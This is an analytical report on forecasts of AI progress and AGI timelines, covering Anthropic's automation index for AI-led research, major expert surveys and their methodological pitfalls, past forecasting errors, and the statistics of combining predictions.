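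### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published the index in the last row. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic examined internal records, including staff messages, and rated 26% of the work in August as AL4. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction. None of the measured work was at AL5.

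This is a very fast change for six months, but nobody outside the company can easily check it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-produced work carries risk.

The index also measures who does the work, not how fast research advances. If the 26% reflects working time, and Claude did that share instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The gain could be larger, because AI also speeds up some of the remaining work. But the rise from under 1% to 26% doesn't by itself mean that progress has doubled in speed, let alone that it is accelerating on its own.

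We also can't tell from the pace of progress alone whether feedback has become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the same competition between feedback and the growing difficulty of research, finds that feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be fast without self-amplifying feedback, for instance because companies hire more researchers. And if companies share their improvements, feedback can become self-amplifying across the industry even when it isn't within any single company.

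An acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to speed up the parts of research that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. Some of those gains are tightly limited. If a program already gets half the possible performance out of a chip, even a much more intelligent AI could make it at most twice as fast. AI could become extraordinarily good at programming and mathematics while improving slowly at tasks that need judgment. It would then not have surpassed humans in general ability.

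A randomised trial would provide much better evidence than staff surveys. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, with the same number of chips, and have outside researchers compare how much each team improved the company's algorithms over several months. If the gain per index point stayed well above 15% across successive models, the case for self-sustaining acceleration would be strong. If it stayed near 5% even as AI led most of the work, Thorstad's bottlenecks would be the most likely explanation.

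## Expert surveys and forecasts

People trust weather forecasters because they can check the forecasts. If a forecaster has announced a 70% chance of rain a thousand times, it should have rained about 700 of those times. Nobody has a record like that for AGI, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, so we can't tell how good AI researchers' probabilities are. Researchers know which methods have begun to work and which problems remain unsolved after years of work, but forecasting decades ahead is a different skill from knowing the present state of the field.

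### The main surveys

AI Impacts runs the longest series of large surveys of AI researchers. It conducted the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

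The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the researchers as a group gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

That date depends on how analysts combine the answers as well as on what researchers guess. Each person gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps take judgment. If half the respondents gave a 90% chance by 2040 and the other half gave 10%, the average would be 50% by 2040, even though no respondent gave that probability.

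The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a different panel of experts, which includes 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy, computer scientists and people from industry. It also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers given between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for when it will happen was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

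The third survey, AAAI (2025), is the one sceptics cite most. It was produced by a leading association of AI researchers and had 475 respondents, 67% from universities and 19% from companies. Landymore reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* that 76% thought "scaling up" current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling means using the same methods with more data and computing power. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the panel's reasons for doubt, such as poor long-term planning, inability to keep learning, and lack of a human-like memory for past events.

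The question behind the 76% was about only one route to AGI, though the figure is often taken as a forecast that AGI is far off. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a smaller survey, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. About 52% said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. But 66% said that it already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 19 of the 103 must have held both views. They presumably expect the breakthrough soon, or think it has already happened.

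### What the dates refer to

Two other sources give much earlier dates. Metaculus combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part, and nearly 2,000 people had answered each of its two main AGI questions by July 2026. The AI Futures Project is a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the group's November 2026 update gave a 35–65% chance that AI will match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027.

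| Forecasters | Date of forecast | What must exist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% by the end of 2027 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | One system that passes four tests, including a Turing test and a video game | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | One system that passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | Median October 2032 |
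| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting panel's experts | April–May 2026 | AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2098 |

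Different definitions explain some of this spread. A program could pass the easier Metaculus tests and still be unable to hold down a job, so it makes sense that the forecast date for those tests is early.

The differing definitions don't fully explain the gap between the two groups' dates. The AI researchers' definition is stricter, because it covers physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people, yet their date for tasks is earlier than the forecasting panel's. The panel also answered more than a year later, when AI was much more capable. The most likely explanation is that the groups contain different kinds of people and the questions took different forms.

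Most of these forecasts concern general ability. Those that require machines to be cheaper than workers also bear on whether economic replacement would be possible, though employers might still choose people. Little of the survey evidence is about control. Portfolio reports that researchers in 2024 gave a median chance of 10% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. We can't tell how much of this figure reflects loss of control rather than extinction.

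### If AGI arrives at all

The forecasting panel's median of 2050 applies only to futures in which the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so their overall probability for 2050 is roughly

$$0.80 \times 0.50 = 40\%.$$

An overall probability of 50% requires a conditional probability of 0.50/0.80, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional figures were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and 62.5% is halfway between them, which corresponds to about 2057. Their unconditional forecast is therefore about seven years later than the headline date. This is approximate, because it multiplies a group's medians as though they were one person's answers.

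*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey of AI researchers, also gives its dates on the assumption that science continues undisrupted. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 30% chance that war alone would derail progress by 2043. Anyone who agrees with them should expect a later date than the survey's, even if they accept everything the surveyed researchers said about the technology.

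### How wording moves the dates

The two answers from AI researchers in the table are 56 years apart, although they should be nearly the same. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, they can do every occupation by then. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported a similar gap in a 2023 survey, with dates of 2047 and 2116.

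AI Impacts put each question to a different random group, so the gap doesn't mean that any respondent contradicted themselves. Respondents may have thought of computer work when asked about "every task" and of jobs like nursing and plumbing when asked about "every occupation". Whatever the cause, anyone who quotes 2042 without 2098 is reporting only one of two answers to almost the same question.

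Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for a year or a probability. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which an AI milestone will have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached, and asks others for the chance that it will be reached by a given year. In earlier rounds, answers given as probabilities implied later dates.

A question put to the forecasting panel in 2025 also had a wording problem. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios, then corrected this after readers objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. An answer of 30% for rapid progress could come from someone who is sure that 30% of the panel will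 choose it, or from someone who sees a 30% chance that everyone will.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a critical forum post, adds that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI. If so, panelists who expected much less progress had no option that matched their view.

### Who answers

AI Impacts received replies from 10% of the researchers it invited in 2024, compared with 15% in 2023. According to the *FAQ* on its methods, the group tries to limit the resulting bias by writing to every author whose address it can find, keeping the invitation vague about the topic, paying participants and sending many reminders.

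Some groups still respond less often than others. In 2023, people whose first degree was from Asia responded 84% as often as the average. They also expected high-level machine intelligence earlier, so a balanced sample would have given a slightly earlier date. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

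Selection could also bias forecasts toward earlier dates, because people who think AI has great potential are more likely to become AI researchers. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leading people in AI safety and related fields, the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Many of them entered the field because they expected AGI fairly soon, which partly explains their agreement.

AI Impacts checked whether worried people had inflated its estimates of risk. Among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median risk was 5%, the same as for all respondents in 2023. This is good evidence about the risk figure, but it doesn't test the forecast dates.

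### Forecasts that came too early

In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and he repeated the prediction in 1965. Simon, a founder of AI research, had helped write some of its first programs. He and Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years for one to beat the champion in a match.

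In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years from when they wrote. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and predictions whose date had already passed looked much like those still open. Most of the predictions came from people who chose to publish a date, so they may not represent what researchers generally thought. But they are a good reason to distrust confident predictions that human-level AI is about twenty years away.

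The 2024 survey date was 18 years away, which falls inside Armstrong and Sotala's window. But the predicted date moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, whereas it would have moved a year later every year if researchers had always said "twenty years". Surveys before 2016 also gave earlier dates than the 2016 survey did. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 and got a median of 2040 to 2050, although they asked about an easier target, a machine that could do most human professions about as well as a typical person.

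More recently, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have been too early. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. That December, its *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Naam argues that the length of the tasks AI can finish inside OpenAI has fallen well behind the original scenario and that the gap is growing.

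### Forecasts that came too late

Expert panels have underestimated AI progress on tests with clear scores. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

In April 2026 the forecasting panel predicted the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best measurement at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that AI was already close to the panel's year-end forecasts with more than seven months to go.

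Mathematics has produced the largest surprise. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in the 2023 survey thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040.

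*AI #196* (thezvi, November 2026) reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since shortened it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Mathematicians still need to confirm that the statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis. A proof produced with a mathematician would fit the 2025 question better than the 2023 one.

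If the proof holds, it doesn't strictly refute the 2023 forecast, because an even chance within 27 years leaves some chance of early success. With the same chance every year, the probability of a solution in the first three years would have been

$$1 - 0.5^{3/27} \approx 7\%.$$

It is unremarkable for one event given a 7% chance to happen, but several such surprises in the same direction, on questions about different abilities, suggest that the panels expected progress to be slower than it was.

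Panels underestimated AI on mathematics and measured software tasks, which are easy to score, while *AI 2027* overestimated it on ordinary work inside companies, which is harder to score. The panels' errors on benchmarks therefore don't justify moving every AGI date earlier by the same amount.

### Who gains from a forecast

Company leaders give some of the earliest dates. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates this as a testable claim and judges it unlikely to come true, though it gives the company some credit for making a prediction. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions.

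Forecasting an early date helps a company raise money and hire, which is a reason to doubt the forecast. But its staff also see systems months before anyone else does, so they may know something the panel doesn't. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encourages people to be suspicious of what she says because an AI company pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

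Critics have interests too. A well-known sceptic would lose standing by changing sides. University researchers, who made up two-thirds of the AAAI sample, can rarely afford to train the largest models, and their work on other methods matters more if scaling fails. Safety organisations find it easier to raise donations when the danger seems close. Nearly everyone who knows the subject well has some such interest, and having one doesn't show that a forecast is wrong. These interests are a reason to prefer forecasters who state exact dates and make shorter-term predictions along the way, because readers can then judge the results instead of guessing at motives.

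### Agreement and disagreement

Averaging many forecasts helps only if the forecasters make different mistakes. If each person's error is typically $\sigma$ years, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error of the average of $n$ forecasts is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

Suppose that $\sigma$ is 20 years and $n$ is 1,580, as in the latest AI Impacts survey. The average would be off by about six months if the errors were independent, but by about 14 years if they had a correlation of 0.5, and surveying another 10,000 people would then reduce the error by almost nothing. AI researchers read the same papers and look at the same charts, so their errors are surely correlated, and their agreement adds little evidence beyond the measurements they all rely on.

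The November update from the AI Futures Project followed a report by METR on Anthropic's internal data. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, METR guessed that AI itself had caused perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Tadepalli had largely endorsed those findings, but objects that they concern only AI research. An AI that is superhuman at AI research might still lack the data it needs to match experts in other fields. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi takes superintelligence in 2027 seriously but thinks some people now treat that possibility as the expected outcome.

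Researchers could test Tadepalli's objection by measuring whether faster AI research also speeds up AI's progress at work where data are scarce and results take months to judge. If AI began to improve at such work as quickly as it has at programming, the early forecasts would look much stronger.

The end of 2027 will also provide a test, though a lopsided one. If one forecaster gives AI a 65% chance of matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by then and a sceptic gives it 5%, success would favour the first forecaster by 0.65/0.05, or 13 to 1. Failure would favour the sceptic by only 0.95/0.35, or a little under 3 to 1.
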